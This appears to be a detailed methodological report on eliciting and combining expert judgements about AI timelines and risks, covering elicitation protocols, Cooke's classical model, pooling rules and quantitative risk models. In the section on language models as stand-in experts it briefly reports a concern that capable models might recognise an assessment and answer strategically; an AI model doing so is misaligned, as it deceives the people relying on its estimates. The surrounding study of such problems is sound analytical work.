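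Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that an official can't compare directly. Analysts therefore stretch or shrink each range to a common level. Let B be the best guess, L and U the lower and upper limits, C the expert's stated confidence and S the level the analyst wants. The usual formulas, which Mandel and colleagues also used, are

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C.

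The engineer's best guess was 2031, and her 70% interval ran from 2028 to 2036. To convert this to a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, or about 1.29. The lower distance grows from 3 years to 3.9 and the upper from 5 years to 6.4, so the new interval runs from about 2027 to 2037.

This calculation is only a convention, because the engineer didn't say how probability is distributed outside her range. The formulas are exact if, on each side of her best guess, she thinks every year is equally likely up to a cutoff. If the probability instead falls off on each side like a bell curve, the right multiplier is about 1.59, and the 90% interval runs from about 2026 to 2039. The linear formulas also give absurd results at the extreme, where a 100% interval would end in 2038, as if the engineer were certain that the data centre could not arrive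 later.

A project can run late by much more than it can finish early, so the engineer might put 25 of her remaining 30 percentage points after 2036. A 90% interval with 5% on either side would then have to extend well beyond 2037. A bell curve fails at the early end because it would put the lower limit of her 95% interval in 2025, which has already passed.

Stretching doesn't correct overconfidence either. If the engineer's "70%" ranges contain the truth only half the time, her converted 90% ranges will also miss too often. A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, concludes from the research that no mathematical fix will work consistently, though some psychological techniques might help a lot. The best solution is to ask the engineer whether she sees a 5% chance of a date after 2037. If she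 is unavailable, the analyst should publish her original answers beside the converted ones and check whether a different multiplier would change the decision.

### Four ways to organise a group

An elicitation protocol also determines whether the experts talk to one another. They do not in Delphi, RAND's method of repeated anonymous questionnaires, which others have since applied to AI risk.

The IDEA protocol, named after the steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a group discussion. Experts first answer alone, then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, without having to reach agreement. They then answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

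The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private answers and a discussion, but the experts then try to agree on a single distribution. If they can't, the organisers may average their views.

The fourth process comes from US nuclear safety, where the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published guidance in 1997 on estimating how often earthquakes of a given strength would shake a nuclear plant. In the more demanding versions of the process, specialists present data and defend rival models at a series of workshops. A separate group of evaluators questions the specialists and builds a distribution that represents the full range of technically defensible views. Peer reviewers follow the work throughout. This division of roles would suit AI, because company employees could argue for their interpretation of the evidence without supplying any of the probabilities.

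| Protocol | Who talks to whom | When experts give numbers | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts communicate only through the organisers | In every round, usually two or more | Several rounds of questionnaires; no meeting |
| IDEA | Experts talk to one another, in person or online | Privately before and after the discussion | A facilitator and two rounds; about 20 questions a day |
| SHELF | Experts talk to one another, usually in a workshop | Privately before the discussion, then as a group | A skilled facilitator and long discussions, so fewer questions |
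| SSHAC, higher levels | Specialists argue before evaluators, who question them | Evaluators give provisional numbers, then final ones after feedback | Often several years and millions of dollars |

Researchers have not shown that any of these methods is the most accurate. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols properly. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* likewise found that almost every choice of method had little empirical evidence behind it.

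Delphi has the longest record, with mixed results. Reviews cited by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* find that accuracy can improve from round to round, but not reliably. Improvement seems to depend on whether the experts see one another's reasons as well as their numbers. One attempt to elicit probability distributions by Delphi ran into long delays, possibly because the experts could not talk to the facilitator or one another to clear up misunderstandings.

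Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions about world events. Most participants' average Brier scores improved after discussion, and those who commented and shared material more often tended to score better. But no comparison group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. The active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

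There is much less evidence for SHELF. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite one study, with three experts, in which the group's agreed distribution was better than any expert's first estimate. They believe it was the first study to measure SHELF's accuracy. SSHAC can hardly be tested directly, because its studies often concern earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years or less often. SSHAC's main strengths are a thorough record and independent review, which matter greatly to a regulator who must defend a number in public.

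For most questions about AI, IDEA is a sensible default. It costs far less than SSHAC, lets experts correct misunderstandings, and produces two sets of individual answers that the organisers can later score. SHELF is better if a model needs one agreed distribution and the experts can spend a day on a few quantities. Delphi works for a large or scattered panel if the organisers circulate reasons. Only a decision on the scale of licensing a nuclear plant would justify the full SSHAC process. Organisers can also leave out discussion and test each expert with seed questions instead.

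### Correction and false agreement

Discussion is most clearly useful when an expert has misread the question or lacks a fact that a colleague knows. The superforecaster who misread LEAP's question about the pace of AI progress might have noticed the mistake in a five-minute conversation. Discussion can also make experts less certain, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found in a study of environmental risks to bays in New Zealand.

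Experts on a panel may agree without having learned anything. Junior members may defer to a famous colleague, or keep quiet because dissent could damage their reputation. Suppose five experts make independent estimates of a date, each with a typical error of five years. The average has a typical error of about 2.2 years (5/√5). If four of them copy the first, the typical error remains five years, although the panel appears unanimous.

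CCSP compared individual experts' estimates of how much airborne particles affect the climate with the consensus range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the comparison suggested that the consensus range was too narrow. Morgan has found other IPCC judgements that were narrower than those of the individual scientists he interviewed. The individual ranges were not necessarily right, but the consensus hid real disagreement. Morgan advises the panel to question its authors separately before they start working towards a consensus.

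A facilitator can influence which way a discussion goes. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups had to choose the best of several job candidates, with the relevant facts spread among the members. Some groups had first practised reaching a consensus, and others had practised arguing. In both kinds of group, 11% of members favoured the best candidate before the discussion. Afterwards, 67% favoured that candidate in the groups that had practised arguing, compared with 22% in the groups that had practised reaching a consensus.

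In a study of 211 teams, discussion improved accuracy only when the more accurate members were already more confident. This is a problem for panels on long-range AI questions, because nobody yet knows whether the most confident experts are the most accurate.

Organisers can check for false agreement by keeping the answers from before and after the discussion and asking each expert to explain any change. Suppose five experts' median dates for the 5-gigawatt data centre range from 2029 to 2045 before the discussion and from 2030 to 2033 afterwards. The experts with the latest dates had good reason to change them if they had thought the site must be a single building and then learned that the question allows several. But if they changed their dates after a well-known executive spoke and can give no new reason, the organisers should report the original spread of 16 years.

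## Testing experts and combining their answers

An official who receives widely spread dates must still decide how much to trust each expert. Hanea and colleagues advise weighting experts only by measured performance, not by peer ratings or citations. The best-known way to measure performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the late 1980s. It uses experts' answers to seed questions to set each expert's weight in the pooled answer.

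### Scoring calibration

Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the calculation. Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. A calibrated expert should find about 5% of the true values in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) be these probabilities, and let s be the shares of the true values that fell into each bin. With N seed questions, the model compares the two by calculating

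2N · Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero when s equals p and grows as they diverge. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, it roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three, because the fourth share follows from the others). The expert's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck.

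Suppose that two experts, Ines and Karl, forecast what percentage of tasks a new AI model will complete on each of ten tests.

| | Below the 5% quantile | From there to the median | From the median to the 95% quantile | Above the 95% quantile | 2N · Σ s ln(s/p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a calibrated expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Ines | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
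| Karl | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

For Ines, the sum is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.531, which the model multiplies by 20. Five of the ten true values fell outside her 90% intervals, and a calibrated expert would get a result this bad only about 1% of the time. Karl's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require four and a half true values in a bin.

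The score also detects bias. If all ten values fall below an expert's medians, the score is only 0.003, even if the expert's 90% intervals contain nine of the ten, as good calibration would suggest. An expert who always overestimates how well new AI models will perform would produce this pattern.

### From scores to weights

The model also rewards narrow distributions. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's information score for the question is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability in each of the expert's bins and r is the share of the range that the bin covers. The analyst averages this score over all the seed questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

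Suppose the range for one test runs from 0% to 100%. Ines gives quantiles of 40%, 50% and 60% and gets an information score of 1.15. Karl gives 30%, 50% and 70% and scores 0.55. In this example, halving the width of the interval roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. If Ines and Karl are equally informative on the other nine tests, their products are 0.016 and 0.456, which gives Ines 3% of the weight and Karl 97%. In practice, calibration matters far more than information because the best and worst calibration scores in a real panel usually differ by a factor of at least 10,000. An expert with a calibration score near the bottom of that range cannot make up for it by giving narrower intervals.

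Experts below the cut-off get no weight. Cooke includes a cut-off because it means experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different ones, scores each pooled distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores. This often excludes experts who scored well but would add little to what the remaining experts cover.

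### The evidence for weighting

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, gathered 49 studies in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 seed questions from their own fields, such as volcanoes, air traffic and drug-resistant infections. Only 140 of the experts had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels included one or two of them, so identifying them could be valuable.

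Early studies compared performance weights with equal weights on the same questions used to set the performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that this can't show whether the weights work on new questions. It also objects to judging the combined answers by the product of calibration and information, since the model uses the same product to set the weights.

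Cooke and colleagues dealt with the first problem by using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. For a study with ten questions, for example, they repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing eight. Performance weights had a higher average score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their score was typically 1.63 times as high. The advantage was larger when the panel's best expert had a calibration score above 0.5.

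The 1.63 is still a ratio of the model's own scores. Performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on calibration, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but scored higher overall because the distributions they produced were narrower. Two test questions are also too few to detect much overconfidence, which favours narrower distributions.

The paper's results on single best estimates don't depend on the model's scores. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as with the median of an equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling them. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and that was on the same questions used to set the weights.

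Tests outside this collection are rarer. Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to one group in the intelligence forecasting tournament and measured the result by Brier score. The weights improved the score slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. This test did not hold questions back either. The group's members had all forecast well the year before, so they may have differed too little in skill for weighting to help much.

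Critics of weighting also doubt that experts differ in any stable way. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If the differences between experts were due only to luck, the real panels should look like the reshuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the reshuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck. The differences are therefore real within a set of seed questions, but whether they carry over to other questions depends on how the organisers chose the seed questions.

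### Few questions and shared surprises

Most studies have about ten seed questions, so a few answers can change the weights drastically. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Only eight experts received weight in any of these recalculations, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the team left out.

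Seed questions may also provide less information than their number suggests. The chi-square comparison assumes that they are independent, but Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that they often share a cause. For instance, several may ask about the same indicator in different regions, so that one unexpected event moves all the answers together. A calibrated expert who misses that event can then get a very low score. In simulations with strongly related questions, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten questions, and 68% did with a hundred.

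Calleo corrects for this by replacing N with the effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the questions are related. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of them carry less information than 15 independent ones.

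The ten AI tests that Ines and Karl forecast would probably have this problem, because better training methods tend to raise scores on many tests at once. If the ten tests provide only as much information as five independent ones, Ines's calibration score rises from 0.01 to 0.15 and her share of the weight rises from 3% to 25%.

The correction makes the scores less misleading, but it doesn't necessarily make the pooled forecast more accurate. In Calleo's simulations, corrected weights did about as well as uncorrected ones, or slightly worse. The cut-off made a larger difference. Compared with equal weights, uncorrected weights reduced forecast error on new questions by 16–19% with no cut-off, but by at most 6% with the usual optimised cut-off. The optimised cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, which lost most of the benefit of having a panel. The experts were simulated,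 and some really were better informed, but the result suggests that organisers who use performance weights should also calculate them without a cut-off.

### Choosing seed questions for AI

Seed questions work best when they closely resemble the target questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices to test experts who were forecasting future ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treated several language models as a panel and gave each a separate weight for each subject. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though they were not best on every measure. In both cases, the organisers could find seeds of the same kind as the target questions, which they can't do for questions about AGI in 2045 or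 unemployment in 2050.

Near-term AI milestones are the obvious substitute. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends seed questions about events that have not yet happened, which suits AI because experts may remember published test results. Organisers would have to wait some months for the answers. They should also ask panellists from AI companies whether they have seen unpublished results.

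A panel forecasting how many clerical jobs AI will replace in five years could answer several kinds of seed question whose answers the organisers can check within a year.

| Seed question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| What share of tasks will the best new model complete on a test of office work? | Knowledge of AI's abilities |
| What will it cost to have a model process 1,000 invoices? | Knowledge of costs |
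| What share of firms will report using AI in the next official survey? | Knowledge of adoption |
| How many payroll clerks will the next official employment figures show? | Knowledge of the labour market |

An expert may do well on one type of question and badly on another, so the organisers should report results by type as well as in total. Asking several questions of each type would make these results less dependent on luck. Calleo recommends recording what each question measures, where and over what period, so that the analyst can later estimate how many independent questions the set is equivalent to. In the ice-sheet study, the team spent more time agreeing on the best set of seed questions than generating them.

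For a question decades away, even a good set of seeds has a serious weakness, because one year's progress can determine which experts get the weight. Suppose half the panel always expects fast progress in AI, half always expects slow progress, and the next year happens to be fast. The optimists will do well on most of the seeds and receive almost all the weight, which would have gone to the pessimists in a slow year. The reshuffling test can't detect this problem, because the optimists did do better on that set of questions. Holding out a few questions at random doesn't help either, since the same fast year affects those too.

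Forecasts for the next year also draw on different knowledge from long-range forecasts. An expert may know which models companies are already training and which data centres they are building, but that knowledge doesn't help much in forecasting 2045.

Near-term seed questions are therefore more useful for identifying poor judgement than for confirming good judgement. If an expert's 90% intervals contain only half the answers on unrelated questions about next year, an official has good reason to distrust the same expert's narrow range for AGI. An expert who does well has shown only that they can describe their uncertainty about the near future. Organisers can reasonably weight experts by their seed results when a question resolves within a few years and resembles the seeds. For AGI or extinction, they should publish the seed results beside each expert's answer but not use them to weight the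 answers.

### Three rules for pooling a probability

If the organisers don't use performance weights, they still need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose three experts put the probability of a major AI accident within ten years at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or 9.4%.

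A government considering a precaution with a break-even probability of 15% would adopt it under the first rule and reject it under the other two. The rules also differ in how the combined probability changes when one expert's answer becomes more extreme.

| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 1.0% |
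| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 10% | 32.5% |

An official who believes that one of the three experts has the correct probability, but has no idea which, should use the mean. When the event is unlikely, the mean depends mostly on the highest answers. It barely changes if the most sceptical expert says one in 100,000 instead of 1%, even though that is a much stronger claim.

The median suits a panel in which some people may have misread the question or typed an extra zero, because a few wild answers can't move it far. But it ignores how far apart the experts are, so someone with unique evidence of danger has no more effect on it than someone who is slightly worried.

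When forecasts are pooled with the geometric mean of odds, a move from 1% to 10% counts about as much as one from 10% to 50%. Very small probabilities can therefore shift the result a lot, which makes sense only if the experts can tell one in a thousand from one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with "1-in-X" answers suggests that many people can't. A single answer of 0% also makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts answer.

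Its main attraction is that new evidence has the same effect before and after pooling. Suppose a test gives a result that all three experts consider three times as likely if the accident will happen as if it won't. Each expert's odds triple, so their probabilities become 2.9%, 25% and 75%. The pooled odds triple too, and the pooled probability is 23.8% whether the analyst updates first or pools first. With the mean, the analyst gets 34.3% by updating each expert and then averaging, but 43.4% by averaging first. These answers differ because the expert who gave 50% had considered the result more likely than the others had and, on the reasoning that justifies the mean, now deserves more than a third of the weight.

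None of these rules is correct for every panel. The organisers should choose one before they see the answers, explain its assumptions, and check whether a different rule would change the decision.

### Pushing the pool towards 0 or 1

If experts have separate pieces of evidence, any average of their answers will be too cautious. Suppose an AI company's history suggests a 50% chance that it will release a model by June. One analyst then sees a job advert, another a chip order and a third a draft contract. Each clue alone justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. All the rules above give 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three analysts had read the same job advert, 70% would be right.

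An analyst can allow for separate evidence by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the probability away from 50%. In this example, the right power is three if the clues are independent, one if they are identical, and between one and three if they partly overlap. The analyst can estimate the power from the panel's record on past questions of the same kind.

The adjustment can be badly wrong if the starting point isn't 50%. Suppose that an accident happens in 1% of cases, and three inspectors with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 10%. Each inspector's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so together it raises the probability to 93%. An analyst who cubed the pooled odds of 1 to 9 would instead get about 0.1%. The adjustment should move the pooled estimate away from what the experts believed before they saw their separate evidence, but there is no agreed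 starting point for an AI catastrophe. Experts on that subject have also mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how to interpret them, so organisers have little reason to make the pooled estimate more extreme.

### Averaging dates

When experts answer with dates, the analyst also has to choose between averaging the dates at which each expert reaches a given probability and averaging the probabilities they give for each date. Suppose one expert's 90% interval for AGI runs from 2028 to 2032 and another's from 2058 to 2072. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval of 2043 to 2052, but each expert thinks there is less than a 5% chance that AGI will arrive in that period. Averaging the probabilities gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and about the same chance by 2055, which correctly shows that the experts disagree about whether it will come early or late.

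*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested both methods on the seed questions from the 49 studies. Averaging quantiles, which is equivalent to averaging dates, gave calibration scores below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with two for averaging probabilities with equal weights. Averaging quantiles produces an interval about as wide as a typical expert's, however much the experts disagree.

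The choice of method also changes the central estimate. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi give an example with two skewed distributions of the same shape, with medians of 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the pooled distribution is 3. If these were years until AGI, the two methods would give dates two years apart. In a real elicitation on food safety, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, whereas the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

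Averaging median dates also leaves out anyone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive, which makes the pooled date too early. Averaging probabilities includes them, since they can still give AGI, for example, a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 30% chance by 2100.

Averaging quantiles is appropriate for filling a gap in one person's answers. If an expert has given distributions for the power use of data centres in 2028 and 2032, an analyst can average the two sets of quantiles to get a distribution for 2030. Averaging the probabilities instead could make 2030 look more uncertain than 2032.

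### When to keep the answers apart

All these rules are useful only if a single number is worth having. Morgan and others argue against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it, and their argument is strongest when experts disagree about how the world works.

Suppose one expert thinks AI will soon take over AI research and speed up its own development, and gives AGI an 85% chance by 2035. Another thinks that slow experiments and scarce chips will prevent this, and gives 5%. The average is 45%, which neither expert believes. It might be the right probability for an official who finds the two theories equally plausible, but it is a poor guide to planning. If the first theory implies that the largest data centre will need 20 gigawatts and the second implies 2, a grid planner who prepares for the average, 11, will build far too little or far too much.

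The average also doesn't show what the official could learn by waiting. Suppose that under the first theory, there is an 80% chance that an AI system will independently produce a publishable research paper by 2028, and under the second, a 10% chance. If it happens, an official who started with equal confidence in both theories should raise the probability of the first to 89% and the chance of AGI by 2035 to 76%. If it doesn't, the chance of AGI should fall to about 20%. These figures assume that the result would not change either expert's estimate. The 45% is therefore likely to be out of date by 2028, and the official can prepare a plan for each result. A seed question can help to choose between theories in this way only if they predict different answers, and most questions about next year's test scores would not separate these two experts.

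Hanea and colleagues accept that organisers should keep the individual answers, but argue that decision-makers often need a combined one. They add that past performance can help to show whether an outlier is worth hearing or merely wrong. This is a good argument where experts have a relevant record, as they may on data centres or the price of computing, but it doesn't help with AGI or extinction, where nobody has such a record.

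Before pooling the experts' answers, the analyst should work through the decision with each answer separately. If every answer falls on the same side of the break-even probability, the official can act without a pooled number. If the answers fall on both sides and the experts share a theory but read the evidence differently, pooling them is reasonable. If the experts hold different theories, the organisers should group the answers by theory and report each group's range and the evidence that would change its members' minds.

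## Estimating AI's impacts with conditional questions and risk models

Two experts can give the same probability for opposite reasons. Suppose each puts the chance of a hugely damaging AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid at 5%. One thinks AI will easily be capable of such an attack but that grid operators will stop nearly every attempt. The other thinks the operators are almost defenceless but doubts that AI will become good enough at hacking. They would recommend different policies, and pooling their answers would hide their disagreement.

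The question "How bad will AI be?" needs splitting into separate questions about what AI will be able to do, whether anyone will use it to cause harm, how often safeguards will fail, and how much damage will follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that an AI system's score on a capability test is only an input to a risk estimate.

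### How errors multiply

Suppose the government considering the £2 billion precaution, which has a break-even probability of 4%, asks an expert about each step separately. The answers below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step within the next ten years | Best estimate | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI that can break into grid control systems becomes available | 70% | 50–98% |
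| Use: someone attacks the grid with it | 40% | 20–80% |
| Safeguards: the attack gets past the grid's defences | 30% | 15–60% |
| Harm: the damage reaches £100 billion | 40% | 20–80% |

The best estimates multiply to 3.4%, just below the break-even probability. The lower limits multiply to 0.3% and the upper limits to 38%. Each limit is within a factor of two of its best estimate, but the product can be wrong by a factor of 11 in either direction.

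If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, and the 90% interval for the product runs from about 1% to 12%, assuming each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But an expert who underestimates AI's hacking ability will probably underestimate both the number of attackers and how often they get through. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to between 0.5% and 23%.

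Multiplying best estimates can also lead to the wrong decision. Overshooting by a factor of three adds more to the average than undershooting by the same factor takes away. The average probability in this example is therefore about 4.4% if the errors are independent and about 6% if they are correlated. A government that cares about average cost should take the precaution, although the product of the best estimates suggests otherwise.

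Adding more steps makes each one easier to judge but also introduces errors. An expert who splits the capability step into three parts and cautiously gives each 80% has lowered the probability of the whole step to 51%, perhaps without meaning to. A chain also covers only one route to the harm. If there were three independent routes, each with a probability of 3.4%, the chance that at least one would lead to the harm would be nearly 10%.

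### Building a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of chain into a full procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed the method on cyberattacks. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

The team first chooses scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Standard lists of all three give 560 combinations, too many to model. The team keeps those that are common in past incidents, drops implausible ones such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and adds a few that AI might make possible.

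Each scenario then becomes a set of parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year to extort money from hospitals, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If AI raised only the success rate by half, the damage would rise to $30 million, but if it raised all four numbers by half, the damage would rise to about $101 million.

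The team next estimates every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past frequencies and incident reports. A specialist reviews the estimates. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that the expert checked the probabilities carefully, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

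To estimate how much AI adds, the method links each parameter to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which developers test AI models. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five, from easy to hard. Experts then answer questions of this form: if this is the hardest task that a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to succeed at this step? An analyst can then interpolate between the answers to estimate the risk from a new model as soon as its test score is known. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, giving private estimates, each with a range, before and after a discussion. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

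Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. Using one expert per run preserves some of the correlation between errors, because an expert who expects AI to help attackers at one step will often expect it to help at others. The thousands of results form a distribution that lets the team make statements such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

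The simulation estimates expected damage, so its results reflect the experts' uncertainty about the yearly average, not the variation from year to year. If all the experts agreed that an attack costing $10 billion had a 1% chance of happening each year, the simulation would give an expected damage of $100 million a year with no uncertainty, although the actual damage in any year would be either nothing or $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

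### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, and a risk model with dozens of parameters needs hundreds of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using a language model in place of the experts. They gave it five invented profiles, such as a practical-minded specialist in simulated attacks. Under each profile, the language model analysed a benchmark task, estimated how much an AI that could solve it would help an attacker, and checked its answer for overconfidence. The team then averaged the five estimates.

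They call this a simulated Delphi study, but the procedure they describe lacks the feedback that defines Delphi, because the five simulated experts never see one another's answers. Estimates from five profiles of one language model are also likely to share most of their errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by only 4%.

The team mostly checked whether the answers made sense. The simulated experts gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI, and their estimates changed sensibly when the team varied the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences. Estimates for the same AI models differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when based on two different benchmarks of hacking ability. The trends and reasoning also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

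These results show consistency rather than accuracy. The two human groups differed, so a close match with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report further doubts from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They warn of circularity, since the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as its source. More capable models might also recognise that they are taking part in an assessment and answer strategically. Officials may give less weight to a machine's estimate than to a human expert's, even if the machine forecasts better.

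For now, language models are most useful for work that people can check. They can draft initial estimates, find the parameters that affect the result most, and repeat the calculation when a new AI model appears. Human experts can then spend their time on the few parameters that could change the decision.

### Doubts about the models themselves

Murray also co-wrote the workshop paper, and many of its criticisms come from people who build such models. Much of the discussion was about correlations between parameters. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Estimating every correlation would require more expert judgements, which may be too uncertain to improve the result.

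Participants also doubted that more detail makes a model more accurate when the data are poor. A long list of precise inputs can make a model look accurate when its answer depends on a few guesses. Most models assume fixed defences, but defenders adapt within hours during an attack and from month to month between attacks. The baseline is also becoming harder to estimate, because attackers increasingly use AI without anyone knowing.

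No model covers every scenario, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. If a model covering ten scenarios shows more damage than a regulator will tolerate, the regulator has good reason to act, provided that the inputs are sound, but a lower result doesn't show that the AI system is safe.

Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, whereas insurers can check a flood model against flood records. The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models' estimates of annual damage may differ tenfold even though both show one safeguard reducing it more than another. That ranking may be enough for an official choosing between the safeguards. Agreement between models is less reassuring if they draw on the same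 experts and benchmarks.

### What experts expect safeguards to change

An organisation without the resources to build a full risk model can ask experts a few conditional questions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this for AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They answered first without any assumption, then assuming various AI capabilities and safeguards.

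| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would require the most advanced models to be proprietary and protected against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous help. Companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material would also have to screen customers and orders. Judging by the medians, the experts expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Reducing the annual risk of such an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, since each one would kill at least 100,000 people. An official can compare that figure with the cost of screening.

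The forecasts also indicate how likely the experts thought the question's assumption was, namely that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if that happens can't consistently put its probability above 20% (0.3/1.5), because that possibility alone would then contribute more than 0.3%. Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, but most of the experts did expect the capability only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had it by April 2025. An official still shouldn't simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would have other dangerous abilities, which o3 may have lacked.

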